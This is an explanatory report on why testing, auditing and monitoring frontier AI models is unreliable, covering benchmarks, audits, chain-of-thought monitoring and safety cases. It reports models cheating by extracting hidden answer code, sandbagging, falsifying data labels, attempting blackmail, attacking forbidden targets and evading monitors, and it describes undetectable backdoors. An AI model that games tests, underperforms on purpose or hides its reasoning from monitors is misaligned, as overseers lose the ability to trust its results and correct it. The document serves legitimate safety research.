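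OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which it had already been using for some months. In eight months, the share of its public tasks that frontier models passed rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of this benchmark too. Software engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

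Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that checked too little to catch an incomplete repair. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the total. The score doesn't show whether the model passed them by guessing hidden requirements, submitting incomplete work, or remembering the answers.

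Both audits probably missed some flaws. The first covered only problems that were difficult for o3, so it was unlikely to catch tests that were too easy to pass. The second covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. Tests that reject correct work also matter for safety, because they make a model look weaker than it is and might lead a developer to conclude that the model does not need stronger safeguards.

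Scoring can go wrong even when the tasks are sound. Nayan and colleagues first used a keyword search to judge whether a model had complied with a harmful request. By this measure, changes in wording made a significant difference in 1 of 140 comparisons. When a language model judged the answers instead, the number rose to 21.

### When the hardest tasks are too easy

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures how long a software task can be before a model fails half the time. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled human needs to do it, and calls the result the model's time horizon. METR needs both tasks that the model can do and harder ones that it can't to find this horizon.

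METR is running out of harder tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's most difficult tasks take people about 30 hours, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR estimated that model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR has to pay people to do them first. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find a good programmer with a free month.

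METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how evaluators treat such attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
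| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and each has a defect. If cheating counts as failure, the model gets no credit for work it might have done honestly. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for engineering when it demonstrated skill at breaking into a test. If METR leaves the attempts out, it loses all its data on several of the long tasks, which could have set an upper limit.

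METR still concluded that Sol was not far more capable than other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This is a sensible use of background knowledge, but METR's own measurement contributed little to the conclusion. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

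### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers most often measure it by counting how often a model mentions a possible test in the reasoning it writes before answering. Apollo Research did this for Astra in six environments designed to bring out deception and sabotage. According to OpenAI, Astra mentioned a possible test in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort and in 41.1% at the next setting down. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, did so in 27.7% at that lower setting.

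The claim that Astra recognises tests about half the time seems to come from this result, but the figure depends on these six environments as much as on the model. OpenAI also had Astra use simulated tools to continue ordinary programming tasks that OpenAI employees had once given to other models, and found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of cases. The share was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which were real work. The last figure is useful because a model that treated everything as a test would score high without being able to tell tests from real work.

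Counting what a model writes can also miss suspicions it doesn't express. Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so its true rate of suspicion may be higher than the measured rate.

Another method is to have a model read conversations and judge which are tests. The usual score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Nayan and colleagues tried this with 37 open-weight models, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. But many of the models had mainly learned what tests look like. When the researchers added casually worded tests and real requests that looked like exam questions, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had previously done well did no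 better than guessing.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently. Nayan and colleagues found that models' average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. Telling these models that they were outside a test therefore did not make them behave worse on average. Across the experiments, the measures of detection, behaviour and internal signals were mostly unrelated, with only 1 of 15 correlations statistically significant. A developer therefore can't use a single awareness score to decide how far to discount a safety test.

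These models were small, with at most 32 billion weights, and a model told it is being tested may react differently from one that works it out for itself. OpenAI has a little evidence about a stronger model. In the simulated programming work, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misconduct than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had voiced suspicion of a test, the reduction was about 57%. Voiced suspicion therefore does not explain the improvement, although unvoiced suspicion might.

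Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. It might attack outside targets only when it believes they do not exist. The institute does not yet know how much this belief affects Astra's actions. But it notes that models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then exceeded their instructions, so the belief itself can be dangerous.

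### When poor results may be deliberate

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed on a test, to avoid losing capabilities that would help it pursue a long-term goal. The goals that the testers wrote into its instructions strongly influenced this deception, so the result shows that GPT-5 can sandbag under those conditions but doesn't show that it does so in ordinary tests.

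When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it found that the model could do so without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging. A wrong answer may be identical whether the model could not solve the problem or deliberately failed to.

Good conduct in a test is also hard to interpret. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra may be more honest, or it may have learned to behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

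METR had anticipated this in June, when it evaluated Sol. It found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour and so would probably notice worse tendencies too. It also said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI changed Astra's training in several ways meant to improve its conduct, and those changes may have worked, but more tests of the same type would not establish whether they did.

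### Two limits in theory

Better tests might seem to be the answer to all of this, but two mathematical results limit what any test of behaviour can establish.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues imagine a client who pays a dishonest company to train a model. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it choose the model's output by making a small, secret change to an input. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives whatever output the company wants. Otherwise it gives the same output as a model without the backdoor.

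A tester who found even one input on which the two models differed would have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can do. As a simplified example, suppose a tester had to guess a 128-bit secret, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A tester who had made a billion guesses per second since the beginning of the universe would have had roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it.

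The result assumes that the cryptography is secure, that testers have limited computing power, and that somebody planted the backdoor. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a backdoor. A tester who can open up the model might also find the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a second construction that stays hidden even from someone who sees all the weights, but it applies to learning methods far simpler than a frontier model. They also discuss defending against a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to every input so that a delicate trigger no longer works.

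Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, derives a limit that would hold even for a tester with unlimited computing power. The theory starts from the idea that people and machines can respond differently to two inputs only if they can tell them apart. If P(s) is what an agent perceives when it receives the input s, its reply is

β(s) = E(P(s))

where E turns the perception into a reply. Whenever P(s) = P(s′), the agent has to reply to s and s′ in the same way. Each agent therefore sorts all possible inputs into groups that it cannot distinguish, and mathematicians call such a sorting a partition.

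A model can hide that it makes finer distinctions than the evaluator does, but it cannot pass a test that requires distinctions it is unable to make. Suppose there are four inputs, and the evaluator cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. A model that distinguishes all four can deliberately give one answer to 1 and 2 and another to 3 and 4, so that to the evaluator it looks like a model that distinguishes only two groups. A model that cannot tell 2 from 3 has to give both the same answer, so it fails if the evaluator requires different answers.

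Mahran proves that passing every test an evaluator can mark shows at most that the model draws all the distinctions the evaluator draws. It cannot rule out that the model draws more. Trying harder to elicit the model's ability does not change this, though an evaluator who draws finer distinctions can establish a higher minimum for that ability. But no evaluator who sees only behaviour can tell a weak model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly, because their answers are the same.

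The proof assumes that a model can carry out any imitation its perception permits, but real models may not be able to. To pass as a weaker model, a strong one would have to work out how the weaker one answers every question, including which mistakes it makes. The theory also leaves out agents that remember earlier tests. And it concerns telling inputs apart, which is necessary for an ability but not sufficient. For example, a program that only copies its input distinguishes all inputs but has no other ability.

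If a model imitates another imperfectly, an evaluator can detect the difference, but that difference isn't yet evidence of concealment. If evaluators treated every failure to draw a distinction as a sign of hidden ability, they would wrongly accuse honest weak models and clear a strong one that imitates its evaluator perfectly.

Both results are about worst cases, like the proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it is harmful. They do not make it likely that any existing model has an undetectable backdoor or is imitating a weaker one. They do matter when developers argue from behaviour alone that a model cannot do something. That argument assumes the model performed as well as it could on the test, and developers should say why they believe it did.

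### What an imperfect test still supports

An imperfect evaluation can still be useful if people use each result only for claims it can support, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too low is useful to someone who knows about the error.

| Result | Claim it supports | What a stronger claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes a dangerous task | It can reach this result under these conditions | To credit it with the skill in general: it did not remember the answer or exploit the marking |
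| The model fails the task | This much effort does not bring the ability out | To say that it lacks the ability: elicitation was thorough and the model cooperated |
| The model misbehaves | It will do this in some conditions | To expect the same in use: it would also do it if it believed the setting was real |
| The model behaves well | This test did not bring the behaviour out | To expect the same in use: the test resembles use, and the model did not adapt to it |

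Bad results are generally more informative than good ones. The UK institute's exercises showed that Astra can plan an attack on other people's software without being asked, and a developer can act on that without knowing how often it would happen.

A good result on a test means more when another model has failed it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and added an easier target nearby that the model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. Sol's failures show that the test can detect this behaviour, which makes Astra's clean record more informative. But the comparison is fair only if Astra wasn't simply better at recognising the trap, and OpenAI cautions that zero attacks in this test do not establish that Astra would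 respect every real-world boundary.

Testers can also measure the weaknesses of their own tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in the role of research assistant at an AI company. They tested whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. OpenAI had a language model compare simulated programming work with the original records and choose the real one. The language model mistook Astra's simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

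Another advantage of the programming simulation is that OpenAI can later compare its forecast with what happens. The simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. If Astra's rate in real internal use were about half of Sol's, that would be a reason to trust the next forecast of this kind. But even a good record of forecasts would be weak evidence about public use, because the public's requests differ from those of OpenAI's employees.

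The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Testers can remove clues that reveal a test and make the scoring harder to exploit, but nobody knows how reliably future systems will recognise even a well-designed test. METR considers it impossible to tell from ordinary pre-release testing whether models are only getting better at evading monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

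## Can the methods for looking inside AI systems be checked?

Deep access to a model is useful only if people can recognise a problem in it. Investigators can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or study the activity inside its network, which is called interpretability. If they find nothing wrong, either the model is sound or their methods are poor. Researchers can tell which by trying the same methods on models they know to be faulty.

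### Planting a flaw and searching for it

In a planted-flaw experiment, one team trains a fault into an ordinary model and confirms that the new model has the fault and the original doesn't. A second team, which doesn't know what the fault is, then investigates the model for a fixed time. Some of the models it receives should be clean, and it shouldn't know which. The share of faulty models in which it finds the fault is the hit rate, and the share of clean models that it flags is the false-alarm rate. Both matter, because a team that calls every model faulty has a perfect hit rate.

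An early example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). In training, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers. Marks and colleagues taught a language model that reward models have odd preferences, such as for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to satisfy these preferences and hide that it was doing so. Four teams searched for the hidden objective, some with access only to the model's answers and others also with access to its internal activity. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). However, the exercise included no models without a hidden objective, so it could not measure false alarms.

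*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added clean models, meaning ones that did not sandbag (deliberately underperform). A red team of three or four people at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests unless the input contained a password, which let the red team verify their real ability. The other three were clean, though two of them had harmless oddities such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train them.

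| Model | Truth | Blue team's confidence that it sandbags | After the team could also train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

Before it could train the models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three innocent models. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the sandbagger it had missed. Once it could train the models, it caught Cedar but missed the other sandbagger, and it still accused two innocent models. It therefore judged two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each.

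The blue team also used a better method, probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to harmless oddities. The AI Security Institute reports that these false alarms undermined the team's confidence in the probes, so the team gave little weight to the correct warning.

Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of a test restored its full performance on that test. The training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. A developer can still use it to remove suspected sandbagging without first confirming it, although Taylor and colleagues warn that it may work less well on models that sandbag to pursue their own goals. They also consider ten models (including five from a practice game) and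 one blue team too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Better results, with small numbers

Anthropic has since tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's internal work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign models. An AI auditing agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to review its reports. The researcher correctly classified all five models as saboteurs or benign. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur, because the incriminating conversations were obscured by thousands of others.

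Random guessing would classify all five correctly only once in 32 attempts, so the audit probably detects saboteurs of this kind. Its error rates are much less certain. A method that detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of non-saboteurs would clear both of them about as often. The saboteurs also did not try to hide what they did, which Treutlein and colleagues consider the main limitation.

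AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. All the models were trained further to stop them from confessing. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write varied openings for the investigated model to continue. Interpretability tools helped somewhat on the easiest models but made results slightly worse on those with the strongest training against confession. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue but the investigator misunderstood it.

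These are hit rates, and false alarms may be common. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) had a different AI auditor look for hidden flaws in Llama-70B, the model from which the main AuditBench models were made, before any flaws were planted in it. Under one set of instructions to the model, the auditor concluded in only 8% of attempts that there was no hidden flaw. Under two others, it did so in 49% and 53%. Otherwise, it typically invented a vague goal, such as keeping users engaged, that could describe almost any chatbot.

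The planted flaw may also be missing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against a preregistered standard. To pass, a model had to show the planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and far more often than an untrained model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six might not have missed much. The study's detection method worked on all seven, but these were the models that showed their flaws most clearly.

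### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose there is a probability p that a model has a serious hidden flaw. Let h be the hit rate of the audit and f its false-alarm rate. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a flaw becomes

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Take p = 20%, a method that finds 70% of planted flaws, and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The result is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 7.7%

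so a clean audit raises confidence that the model has no such flaw from 80% to about 92%. That is a real gain, but roughly one such model in 13 would still be faulty. The table shows what happens with less favourable rates.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 7.7% | 64% |
| 70% | 50% | 13% | 26% |
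| 20% | 10% | 18% | 33% |

If the false-alarm rate were also 70%, the audit would reveal nothing, because it would flag faulty and clean models equally often.

A second clean audit would reduce the 7.7% to 2.7% only if the two audits miss flaws independently. A method that is bad at finding some kind of flaw will tend to miss it again. In AuditBench, the investigator that could only chat with the model identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When the investigator also had records of conversations from another auditing tool, it found deference in 41 runs and concern for animal welfare in only 37. A second audit can therefore add more evidence if it uses a different method.

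### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

The calculation uses the hit rate for planted flaws, but developers need the rate for flaws that nobody planned. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a finished model on one subject. This can leave a strong trace in the model's internal activity, which makes the flaw easy to find.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much this matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk using several training methods, which they adjusted so that the models showed it about equally often. When they applied four interpretability tools to the models, how easily they could find a quirk depended heavily on how they had planted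 it. A quirk mixed into the model's ordinary later training, which is closer to how an accidental flaw might arise, was often harder to find than one planted in the usual short burst of training. It was harder still to find when a model had learned it from another model's answers.

These models had only about a billion weights and trivial quirks, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown. But the direction of the effect is worrying, because it means published hit rates may be too high. If the hit rate for real flaws were 20% instead of 70%, a clean audit would raise confidence from 80% to only 82%. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check that planted-flaw models are realistic before using them, including whether their internal activity and written reasoning look natural.

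In other ways, planted flaws might be harder to find than real ones. The red team in the sandbagging games was trying to fool the blue team, and Taylor and colleagues note that a flaw that arises by accident may be less well hidden. A model that sandbags as part of a plan might also reason about the plan in writing. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Developers could gather evidence by keeping their audit records and checking, whenever users discover a real flaw, whether the audit had found it.

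### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can have one model read another's written reasoning, called a chain of thought, for signs of misconduct. This reasoning can reveal intentions that the model's actions leave unclear. For example, a poor result in a research task may be an honest mistake or deliberate sabotage, and a note in the reasoning about doing the task badly on purpose would show that it was sabotage.

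The absence of such a note is weaker evidence, because the text is not a complete record of how a model reaches its answer. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Anthropic caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaving out key information it had used. In 2025, researchers including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called reading the chain of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

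OpenAI measures how well this monitoring works by asking a monitor questions about a model's behavior that the researchers can already answer. For example, they add a hint to a problem and check whether the monitor detects that the hint changed the model's answer. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor flags by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the former and clears 90% of the latter scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

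OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors scored lower for Astra at most reasoning lengths, whether they read only its reasoning or also saw its actions. The main cause is that Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length, but it remained in two tests. In those tests, a change the researchers had made to the task influenced Astra's answer, but its written reasoning gave a different, plausible justification.

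Monitors that saw only actions scored higher for Astra than for Sol. In one test, this was because Astra hid a violation less skilfully than Sol did, so a higher monitorability score doesn't always mean that a model is more open.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following a rule about how their reasoning was written, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to change it to reassure a monitor, so a reassuring chain of thought is weaker evidence when it comes from Astra than from its predecessors.

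OpenAI says that most of the worrying results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra respected safety restrictions more often than Sol did. In a test of instructed sabotage, a strict monitor that could see all of Astra's writing and actions caught almost everything, though OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to assign the priority that alerts its security team. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can use unrelated text to hide reasoning it needs for a task. The danger may therefore be limited to tasks that Astra can do without writing anything down, but those tasks are getting longer, perhaps by about a factor of ten according to the UK institute's tests.

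OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has gained more control over its reasoning, but is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not the cause. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the architecture still worries them. Astra reportedly passes information through the same layers repeatedly, and the experts fear that other companies will extend this technique until people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Astra's greater control also affects the embedded assessment that OpenAI announced in November, because one of the four claims Apollo Research will examine is that reasoning about subversion would be detectable.

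### Reading the activity inside

If models write less of their reasoning down, investigators have to look for it in the network. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and its state after each layer is a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to translate such a state into words. They calculate how a tiny change in the state at one layer would affect the final layer, from which the model chooses its words, and average this over 1,000 texts:

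J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Here h is the state, and J is a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix. Multiplying a state by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens. When a user told one Claude model that they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the top words before the model began to answer included "unsafe" and "dangerous". When the dose was 1,000 mg, they included "safely".

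They tested the lens on two models with planted flaws. The first, the model from the 2025 game, tried to please reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of its list even when it was asked what 17 times 23 is, and never appeared for a clean comparison model. An older version of the technique found neither word. The second had learned to exploit flaws in how its programs were scored. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent as it began to answer ordinary programming requests, and almost absent in a clean version.

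This is good evidence that the models' internal activity contains traces of their flaws. It doesn't show how often the method would find a flaw that an auditor doesn't already know about, because Gurnee and colleagues knew the flaws when they chose which words to count. An auditor who didn't know the flaw would see "reward" in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might not notice it. Szablewski and colleagues also tested the lens by counting words related to a quirk they already knew about, and their results varied greatly with how they had planted the quirk.

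Researchers can also use interpretability to establish causes, by changing a model's internal activity and seeing what happens. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant at a company and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. From those runs alone, the rule of three would put the rate in such a scenario below about 1.7%. Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the internal signals for words such as "fictional" and "simulation", and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. Its recognition of the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one, since the altered model still did not attempt blackmail in 93% of runs.

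Finding nothing suspicious with the lens proves much less. The lens works best for ideas that fit into a single token, and it gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues caution that harmful behaviour might become so automatic that it bypasses the activity the lens can read. According to Anthropic, a Claude model still conversed normally when researchers blocked all of that activity, so a great deal of the model's processing happens elsewhere. The lens can strengthen a suspicion or help explain an incident, but it cannot show that a model has no harmful intentions.

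### Proof instead of inspection

Some researchers would rather not have to understand the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out the guaranteed-safety approach, in which a verifier produces a checkable proof that an AI system will meet its safety specification if the mathematical model of the world, or world model, is right. The proof might guarantee only that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

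This would avoid the main weakness of audits. A proof covers every situation in the world model, including those that no tester thought of, and it holds even if the AI system can recognise a test. The main objection is that the proof depends on the world model, which may be wrong or incomplete. Suppose an AI system controls a waterworks, and engineers prove that it will never let the pressure become dangerous. Their world model describes the pumps and pipes but leaves out the operator, who reads the system's messages and can open valves by hand. A misleading message could then cause an accident without contradicting the proof.

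If ε is the proven limit on the probability of harm and w is the probability that the world model leaves out something important, the most that anyone can claim is

probability of harm ≤ (1 − w) × ε + w

With ε at one in a million and w at 1%, the limit is about 1%. A proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change it. An AI system that searches for highly effective plans may increase the risk, because some plans will look both effective and safe only because the world model is wrong.

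Supporters can reply that a world model has no reason to deceive engineers, who can write it in a form that people understand and compare its predictions with measurements. This is persuasive for pumps and pipes, but a general assistant that talks to millions of people would need a world model that includes how people react to what it tells them, and nobody knows how to write one. For narrower systems, researchers could test the people who review a world model as they test auditors, by planting errors in the model and counting how many the reviewers find.

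## How sure can one be of the safety argument itself?

A company with test results, audits and perhaps even a proof still has to argue from them that a model is safe enough to use. That argument can fail even if all the evidence is sound. For example, engineers might correctly prove that a waterworks is safe but leave the operator out of the proof. A safety case puts the argument in writing so that others can look for such mistakes.

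### The parts of a safety case

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a developer can't finish the argument until somebody decides how much risk is acceptable.

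A safety case is structured as a tree of claims. In an example about cyberattacks from Barrett and colleagues' 2025 study of confidence, the top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two sub-claims support it: the system would not give attackers extra help with conventional attacks, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model on attacks no one has thought of, so the developer argues that it would notice a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. That requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to revise the safety case within five more, and engineers to shut the model off within another day. Each of these claims needs evidence, and a reason to think the evidence supports it.

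A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step. One defeater in this example is that monitoring might take longer than a day to notice a new attack. Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which a claim with an unanswered defeater is considered unsupported, and so is every claim above it in the tree. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or assess the remaining risk and openly accept it.

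In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted safety arguments for advanced AI into four types. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system cannot cause the harm. If the system could cause it, the developer can instead use a control argument, a trustworthiness argument (the system will not cause the harm even though it could) or deference, which means relying on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Deference requires someone to argue first that the advisers deserve to be believed.

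### An argument that a model could not scheme

Google DeepMind published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They did not need to know the model's goals, because a model that cannot scheme successfully is harmless in this respect whatever its goals are.

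In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues divide the argument into two premises:

- to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the setting it works in;
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

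The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to find fault with one of them.

DeepMind supported its view of what a schemer would need by comparing the model with an employee. It argued that companies' supervision of their staff has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. A model supervised at least as well would therefore need to be as stealthy as those people. It would also need to know enough about its situation to plan around the supervision, a point for which DeepMind cited earlier writing on deceptive AI.

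DeepMind tested Gemini for stealth and situational awareness to show that it lacked these abilities. The five stealth tests included removing the traces of a forbidden action, wording banned content so that an automatic filter missed it, and steering a person's decision without their noticing. Most of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would realise that it could complete a task only by changing a configuration file. DeepMind concluded that Gemini did worse than humans on the stealth tests and failed the awareness tests.

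DeepMind also listed several reasons its argument might fail. A model might act too fast for its supervisors or write code they can't follow. A company might supervise it less closely than a person because close supervision is expensive. DeepMind had only a few noisy human results for comparison, and the model might have underperformed in the tests. DeepMind still expected the argument to hold for the near future, including for the model's immediate successors within four months.

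### The outside review

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind and relied mainly on what it had published. They applied Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield developed with one other person, so they were bound to find breaches of its rules, but most of their objections would stand without that framework.

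Some of the problems concern the claim itself. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers set their own threshold at more than $1 billion of losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain software that billions of people rely on. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide whether to release the model or had published it purely as research.

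The reviewers then looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary supervision without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a single harmful change to a system with widespread effects.

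These examples have limits. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with covert, deliberate action. But DeepMind's top claim covered any severe harm that a misaligned model might cause, and the reviewers understood this broad wording to be deliberate. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to a claim that broad. It also suggests that a scheming model might need only modest stealth, because disguising the purpose of one change is easier than hiding a long campaign.

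The reviewers judged the tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without enough stealth for real sabotage would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with enough would fail them 70% of the time, perhaps because it lacked the tools it would have at work or underperformed on purpose. Failing the tests would then multiply the odds that the model lacks enough stealth by 0.95/0.70, or only about 1.4. The reviewers gave no such numbers because they thought any would be too subjective.

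The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's results were moderate evidence that Gemini lacks robust stealth on the tasks tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks the stealth that would matter in use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on the configuration-file problem, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They also divided the whole system into eleven components, including the software that gives the model its instructions, its memory, its tools, and the people who approve its work. In their view, DeepMind tested only one component, the language model itself. A model's instructions may contain information about where it is, even if the model could not work that out itself.

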